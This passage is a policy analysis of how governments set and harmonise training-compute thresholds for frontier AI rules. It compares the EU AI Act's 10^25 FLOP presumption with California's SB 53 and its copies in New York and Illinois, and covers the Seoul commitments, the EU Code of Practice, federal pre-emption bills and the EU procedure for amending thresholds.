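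Lehane also argued that states can't carry out tests that need secret information or national-security expertise. That is probably true of most states, but a regulator needs far less expertise to read a report than to test a model. The number of reports may be a harder constraint. An office with five reviewers who each take four weeks over a report can read about 60 a year. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030 implies nearly 80 new ones a year from 2028, and a 10^25 threshold would add many more. A small regulator could reasonably choose a higher threshold than the European Commission's, or ask the Commission to share what it learns.

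Different thresholds can also protect against a mistake in setting them. Nobody knows which number is right, and even the number of models a threshold will cover is hard to predict. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Its median forecast stays between 14 and 16, but the 90% range is 6 to 35. If California's 10^26 turns out to be too high, the EU will at least have information about models between the two thresholds. California's compute threshold gives the EU no similar protection, because it covers no models that the EU's misses. Californians benefit from the EU's information only if the Commission shares it or acts on it.

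The value of experiments is also easy to overstate. The US states that have passed frontier-model laws all use 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so comparing them can't show whether 10^26 works better than 10^25. CSIS describes US states as test beds for AI policy, and these states are testing different duties, such as Illinois's audits. Comparing them with the EU is difficult because its duties, counting rule and penalties differ as well. Michigan's proposed spending test would be more informative because it would select models in a different way.

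Critics of convergence have better evidence for their worry that shared rules end up weak. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support a "minimum common denominator", and thinks the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect" on other states. New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation, a rule on distilled models and a ban on deploying high-risk models as their bill moved towards California's. Industry opposition contributed to these cuts, so the common template doesn't fully explain them. Illinois later made audits mandatory without changing the thresholds, which shows that a state can share a threshold and still add stronger duties. However, a state that wants to cover smaller models may find the threshold hard to lower.

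### Bank capital and chemical testing

International bank rules are a good test of what a common number can achieve. Under the 1988 Basel Accord, regulators in the main financial centres agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, though each country could demand more. The average ratio at major banks in those countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a 1999 working paper from the Basel Committee, the regulators' joint body. The researchers couldn't say how much of the rise the accord caused, but the common minimum didn't pull the average down to 8%.

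Measurement caused more trouble. Regulators later allowed large banks to calculate the risk weights with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 banking groups assessed the same hypothetical loans. For the most extreme banks, differences in calculation could move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. The committee agreed to limit the effect of banks' own models in 2017, nearly three decades after the original accord. The 8% minimum has stayed the same through two rewrites of the accord, though regulators have added further requirements on top of it.

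Chemical regulators kept different thresholds but agreed on how to test. In the EU, a company must register a chemical once it makes or imports one tonne a year. In the United States, a company must notify the government before making a new chemical, but can apply for an exemption for up to ten tonnes a year. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data if the laboratory followed common test methods and quality standards. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals work saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests. The OECD was assessing its own programme, so the estimate may be too high, but the savings didn't require a common threshold.

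South Korea also set its own threshold. From 2019, its law required companies to register new chemicals in quantities of 100 kilograms or more a year. In 2025 the government raised the threshold to one tonne, the same as the EU's, without needing a treaty amendment.

Training compute is more like bank capital than tonnes of a chemical, because developers have to estimate it and have some choice of method. The Basel experience is therefore a reason not to agree on 10^25 FLOP and leave the counting rule for later. The chemical case is encouraging for governments that can agree on how to measure compute but on little else.

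### Three middle options

Governments could adopt one rule for counting compute and keep different thresholds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes principles for accounting standards that companies could apply consistently across jurisdictions. A developer would calculate one total, say 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP including the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and compare it with each threshold. This would remove arguments over what counts, and each government could keep its own view of which models matter. It would not give California any new information about models below its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

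A common floor would set a minimum level of coverage. Governments would agree not to set their thresholds above 10^26, for example, but could choose a lower number. The EU and the US states with frontier-model laws already comply, so the floor would mainly affect countries with no threshold, such as the UK and Japan. It would also need a rule on exemptions, because a country could meet the floor while exempting nearly every developer. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, but its decree has further conditions.

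The third possibility is a common reporting threshold, with national thresholds for heavier duties. Every participating government would receive a short report on models above 10^25 FLOP, and each would decide separately when to require evaluations or audits. Three of the four treaty proposals that give numerical thresholds have two levels, with monitoring or licensing at the lower one and a ban at the higher. The think tank ICFG recommends adding a tier to the EU's law for models with severe systemic risk. The national thresholds could be based on tests of what the finished model can do instead of on compute.

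| Option | Model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU | The same model in California | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counting rule, different numbers | Full duties, as now | No duties, as now | California learns nothing about the model |
| Common floor at 10^26 | Full duties, as now | No duties, as now | Exemptions can empty the promise |
| Common reporting line at 10^25 | Full duties, as now | Short report | Someone has to read the reports and keep them confidential |

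OpenAI suggested an approach that needs no common threshold. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules once it signs the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called this an attempt at regulatory arbitrage. The objection is fair to the proposal as Lehane worded it, because a company could sign the code, break it and still count as compliant in California. The state would also give up its attorney general's power, described in IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, to seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. The proposal would be easier to defend if California accepted the EU paperwork but kept the right to enforce it.

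### A procedure for choosing

Negotiators could work through these questions in order:

1. **What is each threshold for?** If one government wants early notice and the other wants audits, they should negotiate a reporting line and leave the audit thresholds alone.
2. **Do the counting rules agree?** Each side calculates the totals for the same ten or so models. If any model changes sides because of the counting rule, they should settle that rule before discussing numbers.
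3. **What are developers paying for?** Developers give separate costs for counting, reporting and evaluation. If evaluation costs the most, accepting each other's tests will save more than a common number.
4. **Who can read the reports?** If one regulator lacks the staff, the other can share its reports. If neither has enough, they should choose a higher reporting line or ask for less information.
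5. **Who can change the number, and how quickly?** If any change needs a new statute or everyone's consent, the shared number should carry only light duties, so that a mistake does less damage.

For the EU and California, the answers favour one counting rule and a common reporting threshold, with separate thresholds for heavier duties. The two governments have different aims for their laws, and differences in how synthetic data is counted can be enough to put a model above a threshold under one method and below it under another. Evaluation appears to cost developers more than reporting does. California might not need to create a new report for models between 10^25 and 10^26. It could ask for a copy of the notice that the developer already sends to the European Commission, provided that state law kept the copy confidential. A developer that doesn't sell in the EU sends no such notice, so it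 would have to report to California directly.

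## Why the G7, OECD and Seoul texts set no number

Governments that want a common reporting threshold can build on several international texts agreed since 2023, most with both the US and the EU taking part. None of these texts contains a compute threshold.

### What the texts cover

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023, the same month as the Biden order. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing transparency reports.

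At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In February 2025, the OECD turned the Hiroshima code into a questionnaire for companies, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It replaced the questionnaire in May 2026 with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

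| Text | What it covers | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | "the most advanced AI systems" | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | General-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Each company sets its own for risk |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | "frontier AI models or systems", with no definition | Governments plan to identify some for severe risk |
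| OECD questionnaire, 2025 | "advanced AI systems" | None; asks how the organisation defines unreasonable risk |
| OECD questionnaire, version 2.0, 2026 | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Asks how the organisation sets its own for severe risk |

The phrase "most advanced" never needs updating, because it always refers to the best current models. But a developer has to decide which abilities to compare and how close to the best model counts as a match. In Jared Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 scored lower on a capability index than OpenAI's older o1, so OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, even though Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was more than six times the EU threshold.

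EU legislators defined high-impact capabilities in nearly the same words as the Seoul commitments, but added a presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have them. A common compute threshold could therefore supplement the Seoul definition.

In an earlier American text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" from the same company, so no comparison between companies was needed. A small company would have been covered as soon as it improved on its own best model, however weak, while a leading company could have released a model slightly weaker than its best without being covered.

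The OECD's scope is much broader than the G7's. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An ordinary spam filter fits that definition. In version 2.0 of the framework, the OECD sorts respondents by role and asks how many employees they have, but not how large their models are.

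The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. No agreed threshold appears to have followed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, companies made further voluntary commitments. The OECD cites two of them, to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, and neither helps to define a frontier model.

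### How the Seoul thresholds work

A company that signed the Seoul commitments starts by deciding which risks it considers intolerable. It might decide that its models must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It should explain how it chose this threshold, give specific examples and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.

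The company then assesses the model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If the model comes close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights better. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

Companies can base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use it or "other relevant risk factors". The list doesn't name compute, though the last phrase could include it. Two companies can choose different thresholds for the same danger. If one acts when a model helps a novice and the other only when it helps a trained biologist, the same model could be intolerable to the first company and acceptable to the second.

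Governments use compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds for when to add safeguards or stop. The EU requires a company to give notice of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP because of its training compute alone. The Seoul commitments require no such notice, and the model might never come near the company's own threshold.

Risk thresholds and compute thresholds are compatible. CSIS found that most of the frontier AI legislation it compared requires developers to set risk thresholds internally, and most of those laws and bills also use compute to decide which developers are covered.

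### Why there is no number

No participant appears to have explained publicly why the texts leave out compute. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes 25 politicians, executives and researchers, none of whom mentions compute.

Participants did give reasons for keeping the texts general. The G7 asked organisations to follow its code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and accepted that jurisdictions would implement it differently. It called the code a "living document" that it would review as technology changed. In Seoul, the companies reserved the right to change their methods because of the "evolving state of the science", and the ministers wanted more empirical data on some risks. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice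 president of global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on refining methods as the science develops.

The other explanations are inferences. CSIS thinks the Seoul commitments are light because they probably reflect several weeks of negotiation with AI companies, which prefer flexible rules that leave decisions to them. That is plausible, but the companies' wish to set their own risk thresholds doesn't explain why they left the scope undefined. They could have agreed that the commitments covered models above 10^25 FLOP and still chosen their own risk thresholds for those models.

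Disagreement between governments is a more convincing explanation. By May 2024 the US had a threshold of 10^26, the EU was about to adopt 10^25, and the UK, Japan and South Korea had none. Any shared number would have conflicted with the American or the European one, and the other governments would have had to endorse a figure they had not chosen. The American number would also have had little immediate effect, since no publicly known model had yet reached it.

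The G7, OECD and Seoul texts probably set no number more because they are voluntary than because numbers become outdated. Nobody can be fined for breaking a voluntary commitment, so negotiators have less need to settle exactly who it covers. The risk of becoming outdated did not stop the US and the EU from choosing numbers for their own rules, and the G7 had already promised to keep its code under review, so it could have updated a number.

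### What the texts achieved without a number

The Seoul commitments attracted a broad group of companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, one of the first signatories. Four more companies joined the original 16, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). China's government attended the ministerial session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

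The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. In December 2025, ten months after the summit, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including ten of the original 16. The six missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. In an earlier version of its study, METR found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds, so the companies chose similar methods even though they were free to choose their own.

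A company can publish a policy without following it well. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, an outside project cited by CSIS, grades companies on how well they keep their Seoul commitments. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

Participation in the OECD's reporting has grown, from 25 published reports in 2025 to 35 in 2026 as of 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta and xAI, which trained some of the largest publicly known models, do not appear on the list. The OECD (2026) names Mistral AI among the more than 50 organisations that pledged to use version 2.0, but Mistral had not published a report by that date either.

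Many of the other reports come from organisations with no obvious connection to frontier models, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part.

Neither version of the questionnaire asks for training compute, so a report will contain a figure only if the organisation volunteers one. Version 2.0 asks whether an organisation does research on energy use and computational efficiency, but the organisation can answer without giving the compute for any model.

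The form of the reports also makes such figures unlikely. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 and found that 13 described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about specific models, and only one focused mainly on specific models. Training compute belongs to a particular model, so it does not fit naturally in a company-wide report.

A body other than the OECD would have to check even a voluntary figure. Under the rules for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD confirms that respondents are eligible and have answered every question, but does not verify the substance of their answers.

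The reports are hard to compare in other ways too. The first 24 ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some companies wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's model. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the flexible format encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part but made their answers less comparable. The OECD has since replaced many open questions with checkboxes, which should make comparison easier. Readers will be able to count how many companies use outside testers, for example, but still won't be able to identify those that train models above 10^25 FLOP.

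### Letting companies decide whether they are covered

A vague scope lets a company sign a commitment and later decide that it doesn't apply. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so Samsung, for example, could explain its absence from METR's list by saying it has no such models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Samsung had broken its promise or had nothing to report. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Samsung could have said whether any of its models crossed it, and researchers could have checked that answer against their own estimates.

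Maria Koskinen of Saidot, which sells AI governance software, made a related criticism. According to Nordot, she thought letting organisations choose their own risk thresholds might be less effective than setting them at a higher level, as the EU does. Her criticism would apply even if the scope were clear, because a company that accepted it was covered could still set its threshold too high.

Defenders of the texts can reply that some governments or companies would have refused to sign a text with a number in it. Nobody has publicly named one that would have refused, so the claim is hard to test. It seems more likely to be true of governments than of companies. US officials could hardly have endorsed 10^25 for companies they had just told to report at 10^26, and EU officials would have had similar trouble endorsing 10^26.

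A numerical threshold would have made signing easier for many companies. Few developers had disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP even by mid-2025, so several of the 16 signatories would probably have had no covered model in May 2024 and could have signed without taking on much immediate work. The largest developers, whose signatures mattered most, had more reason to object, because a threshold would have removed their discretion over which models to include.

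Governments could ask companies to report the training compute of their largest models, which would bring some of the benefits of a shared compute threshold without requiring them to agree on a number. The OECD could add this question to its reporting form, but it publishes every answer in full and tells organisations not to include confidential information, so companies that keep their compute secret would probably decline to answer.

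The Seoul commitments offer a more suitable route, since signatories have already promised to share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details they can't publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests using this promise to have companies share their expected compute, in FLOP, before a training run. Governments could then compare the figures to see which models a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would cover before negotiating one.

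## Convergence without a treaty: the EU Code of Practice and copied statutes

Governments can end up with similar rules without negotiating them. A company that sells in Europe may find it easiest to follow EU rules everywhere, and legislators may copy a law that another state has passed. Frontier AI companies have adopted safety procedures much like the EU's, and American legislators have copied California's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

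### Does the Brussels effect apply to frontier models?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad by companies that find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. She set out five conditions for it:

- a large market
- a regulator able to enforce its rules
- strict rules
- a target that can't easily move elsewhere
- a product that is costly to split into versions for different markets

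The EU, with about 450 million people, is too large a market for most leading AI companies to give up, though a start-up with few European customers might. The EU's ability to enforce its rules is less certain. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026, and it still relies on developers for their compute figures.

EU rules are generally stricter than American ones. CSIS found that they cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. But Illinois requires outside audits, while a signatory of the EU's code of practice can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have gone further than the EU by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European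 supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome. If a state passed such a law, companies that wanted a single worldwide standard would have to do more than follow the EU rules.

The target can't easily move, because EU duties follow sales to Europeans and relocating a data centre doesn't change them.

Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. Protecting the weights against theft only in Europe would be pointless, since a thief could copy them from a server elsewhere. Testing whether the model can help someone make biological weapons costs the same however many markets the developer sells in. But the developer can easily send its reports only to the European regulator, release the model later in Europe or add a filter for European users. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for testing and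 security, and weak for reporting and release dates.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. The code details how providers can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for providers of any general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, so the 10^25 FLOP presumption largely determines which providers it covers. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train can sign the chapter, but will have no commitments to carry out under it unless the Commission designates that model as having systemic risk or the company trains one above the threshold.

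Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to providers whether or not they sign. Signatories can rely on the code to show compliance, while other providers have to demonstrate it in their own way.

The safety chapter has ten commitments. In practice, a provider does the following:

1. It writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model.
2. It identifies systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
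3. It tests the model and compares the results with risk levels that it defined in advance.
4. It adds safeguards and protects the weights, and does not go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and reports serious incidents afterwards.

The San Francisco company that had until 15 February to notify the Commission would therefore need its framework by 15 March, two weeks after training began. Providers also run lighter tests during development at points they choose. They can set these points by training compute, for example each time the total doubles.

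The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, looked like this:

| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 19 others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, and every Chinese developer |

Companies can join later, so the current list may be longer. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected to the copyright rules in particular. Many of the 26 full signatories are small firms with no known model near 10^25 FLOP, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. Four of the five companies behind the largest models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list accepted the safety chapter, which is a better indication.

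The rule on outside evaluators was among the most disputed. According to CSIS, companies complained that it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, said companies should not "grade their own homework".

### Do companies follow the code outside Europe?

Companies generally publish frameworks about their models, without a separate version for each market. OpenAI has a single framework for California and the EU, which suggests that it finds one process easier to run.

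Manipulation is a better test of the Brussels effect, because the EU code covers it and the US state laws don't. In September 2025, two months after the Commission published the code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which is not limited to models sold in Europe. The change fits the Brussels effect, although Google credited its own research. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, its worldwide policy on severe risks, and left the subject to its usage rules. It signed the EU code a few months later. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the EU, but its main worldwide policy didn't commit it to doing the same elsewhere.

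Companies had adopted most of the other procedures before the EU code existed. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice. CSIS cites an Oxford study that found a great deal of agreement between company frameworks and the code. But this doesn't show that the EU caused the agreement, since the code's drafters could see what companies were already doing.

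Where the code requires more than companies did before, outsiders can't easily tell whether companies also do the extra work outside Europe. Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office, and the public sees summaries at most. Anyone with access to the test records could find out by comparing those for a model above 10^25 FLOP that a signatory sold only outside the EU with those for a European release. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

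CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the resemblance between European and American rules. The first influential text was the Biden order of October 2023, and EU negotiators used its threshold as a benchmark. After that, in CSIS's account, the rules developed together because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the code's transparency working group and a co-author of the California Report. The same few developers lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic, and some of the civil society groups involved shared funders.

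This overlap continues. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. One of its listed contributors now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic. CSIS's explanation fits the order of events better than the Brussels effect does, at least for safety frameworks. It fits manipulation less well, because that risk appears only on the European side.

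SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The developer could cite the EU code there, but California wouldn't be making the code compulsory, because the developer only has to describe its approach. Companies under both regimes still need to plan for the differences, as Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025) advises. Freshfields compares California's incident reports with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the closer match is the EU's separate reporting duty for models with systemic risk.

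### How California's text reached New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the two laws were then quite different. New York's version defined a large developer by compute and would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Governor Hochul signed the Act on 19 December after negotiating changes with legislators. The amending bill, introduced on 6 January 2026, replaced the whole article.

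Much of the replacement text came from California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model using the same threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and its counting rule matches California's almost word for word. Legislators also copied the finding about voluntary frameworks. They replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

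A developer can therefore calculate one total for both states. But New York also copied the gaps in California's counting rule, which doesn't mention synthetic data or set a margin of error. If a court in one state decides whether synthetic data counts, developers will probably expect the other state's courts to follow, though they wouldn't have to.

New York's legislators did make some changes. In California, a large developer can send its summaries of internal-use risks on a reasonable schedule of its own choosing instead of every three months, while in New York the state has to agree to the schedule.

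The copying is clearer in the bills' details than in their general resemblance. CSIS reports that state bills once defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths. California reduced the figure to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then used the same figure. SB 53 was the first of these bills to include loss of control as a risk, and the other three states added it later. Illinois also copied SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, then added mandatory audits.

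The copying was partly intentional. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York for harmonising with existing rules when many people feared a patchwork of state laws. The November report by Ziosi and others says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also predicts that California's early decisions, such as which companies to include and how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risks for years.

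New York's legislators copied SB 53 before anyone could know how well it worked, introducing their amending bill five days after the California law took effect. A month later, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law but that it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The spread of the 10^26 threshold is therefore evidence that legislators found it convenient, but very little evidence that it is the right number.

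### Accepting a federal standard in place of the state's

SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reports, whether it is set by a law, a regulation or a guidance document. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and a developer that wants to follow it must declare this to the state.

The clause also covers guidance documents. Federal guidance is normally voluntary, but a developer that chooses to comply with it under this clause and then fails to do so violates California law. New York has nearly the same clause, but also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report federally.

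The clause doesn't cover safety frameworks, transparency reports or the 10^26 threshold. If Congress required incident reports for every model above 10^25 FLOP, California could accept those reports for models above its own threshold, but the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports under state law.

### Which number is spreading?

Outside the EU, 10^26 is clearly ahead.

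| Threshold | In enacted rules | In proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU | Anthropic's federal framework |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois, South Korea | Massachusetts S. 2630, federal FRONTIER Act |

The South Korean government may have taken its threshold from the Biden order, from California or from neither. The American thresholds are easier to trace. California legislators used the order's 10^26 figure in SB 1047 and SB 53, and other states then adopted it in their own laws.

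The EU's threshold affects developers abroad even where other jurisdictions haven't copied it. An American developer with a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has to evaluate it if it sells in Europe, and its customers in Ohio benefit from the same tests. But no US state can penalise the developer if it stops testing. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, or if the developer left the European market, those tests would become voluntary. Duties can therefore converge while thresholds differ, but for models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP the convergence depends on one regulator.

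Using Epoch AI's data, CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026 and only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The count of three is uncertain, because Epoch had listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 in mid-2025.

Utah may be the next state to pass a frontier AI law. State Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026, which covers safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The duties he describes resemble California's, though legislators could apply them at a different compute threshold.

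### Can the federal government stop the states?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called pre-emption, but so far it hasn't done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created the task force that challenges these laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information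 Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override them.

No court has settled the question, but states can weaken their laws before one does. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any ruling on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The replaced law had no compute threshold, however, and California, New York and Illinois have kept their thresholds.

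A federal statute would be a much greater threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said of such a provision. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase 125-fold in that time.

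Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targeted, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

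Even so, the bill would have spread California's threshold further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26, and much of its definition repeats SB 53. A federal official could raise the threshold but not lower it. With states barred from imposing these duties themselves, extending them to models below 10^26 could have required another Act of Congress.

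The drafters replaced California's revenue test. Their test would define a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over that period would escape California's heavier duties but not the federal ones. The drafters also changed the definition of an affiliate. Read literally, it now covers only companies that control each other through an intermediary, so a parent that owned its laboratory directly would not be an affiliate. This is presumably a drafting mistake.

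The prospects for pre-emption changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach known as floor pre-emption. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The old bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

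A federal floor would let states keep stricter laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and still required no audits, while the federal law required audits above 10^26. California's law would cover more models but require less of the largest developers. If courts compared the laws as a whole, the result would be hard to predict. If they compared them duty by duty, they would probably preserve California's lower threshold for transparency reports and leave audits to the federal law.

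The politics don't entirely favour the states either. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and about 259 in the House, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto, and the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". Many defenders of state power also care more about other subjects. The National Governors Association asked Congress in November to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children, but accepted that the federal government should oversee national and international risks (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Fiefia likewise thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. SB 53 and its copies regulate those risks, so a compromise could protect most state AI laws and still override the three that use a 10^26 threshold.

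## How the EU and US states update their own thresholds

California, New York and Illinois will each decide how long to keep their thresholds of 10^26 operations, unless Congress overrides their laws. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 without new legislation, but California's legislature must pass another bill to change its own. Both thresholds were still in place in late 2026, although the Commission had been considering a change for well over a year.

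### The Commission's power to change 10^25

The European Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. The article sets no date or direction for changes. Its examples of relevant developments are better algorithms, which can be a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which can be a reason to raise it.

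A change would go through these steps:

1. Commission officials gather evidence, consult experts from the member states and draft the act. This might take three to six months.
2. They normally publish the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. The Commission revises the draft, adopts it and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Allow one or two months.
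4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. They can reject the act but not amend it. If both say early that they won't object, the wait is shorter.
5. The Commission publishes the act, which normally takes effect within a few weeks.

The total is about 8 to 16 months, or 5.5 to 10 months if counted from publication of the draft. The law fixes only the objection period (Article 97), and the other durations are estimates.

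It is hard to gather enough votes to object to a threshold change. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany have about a third of that population, so if both supported a higher threshold, nearly every other country would have to vote against it for the Council to object.

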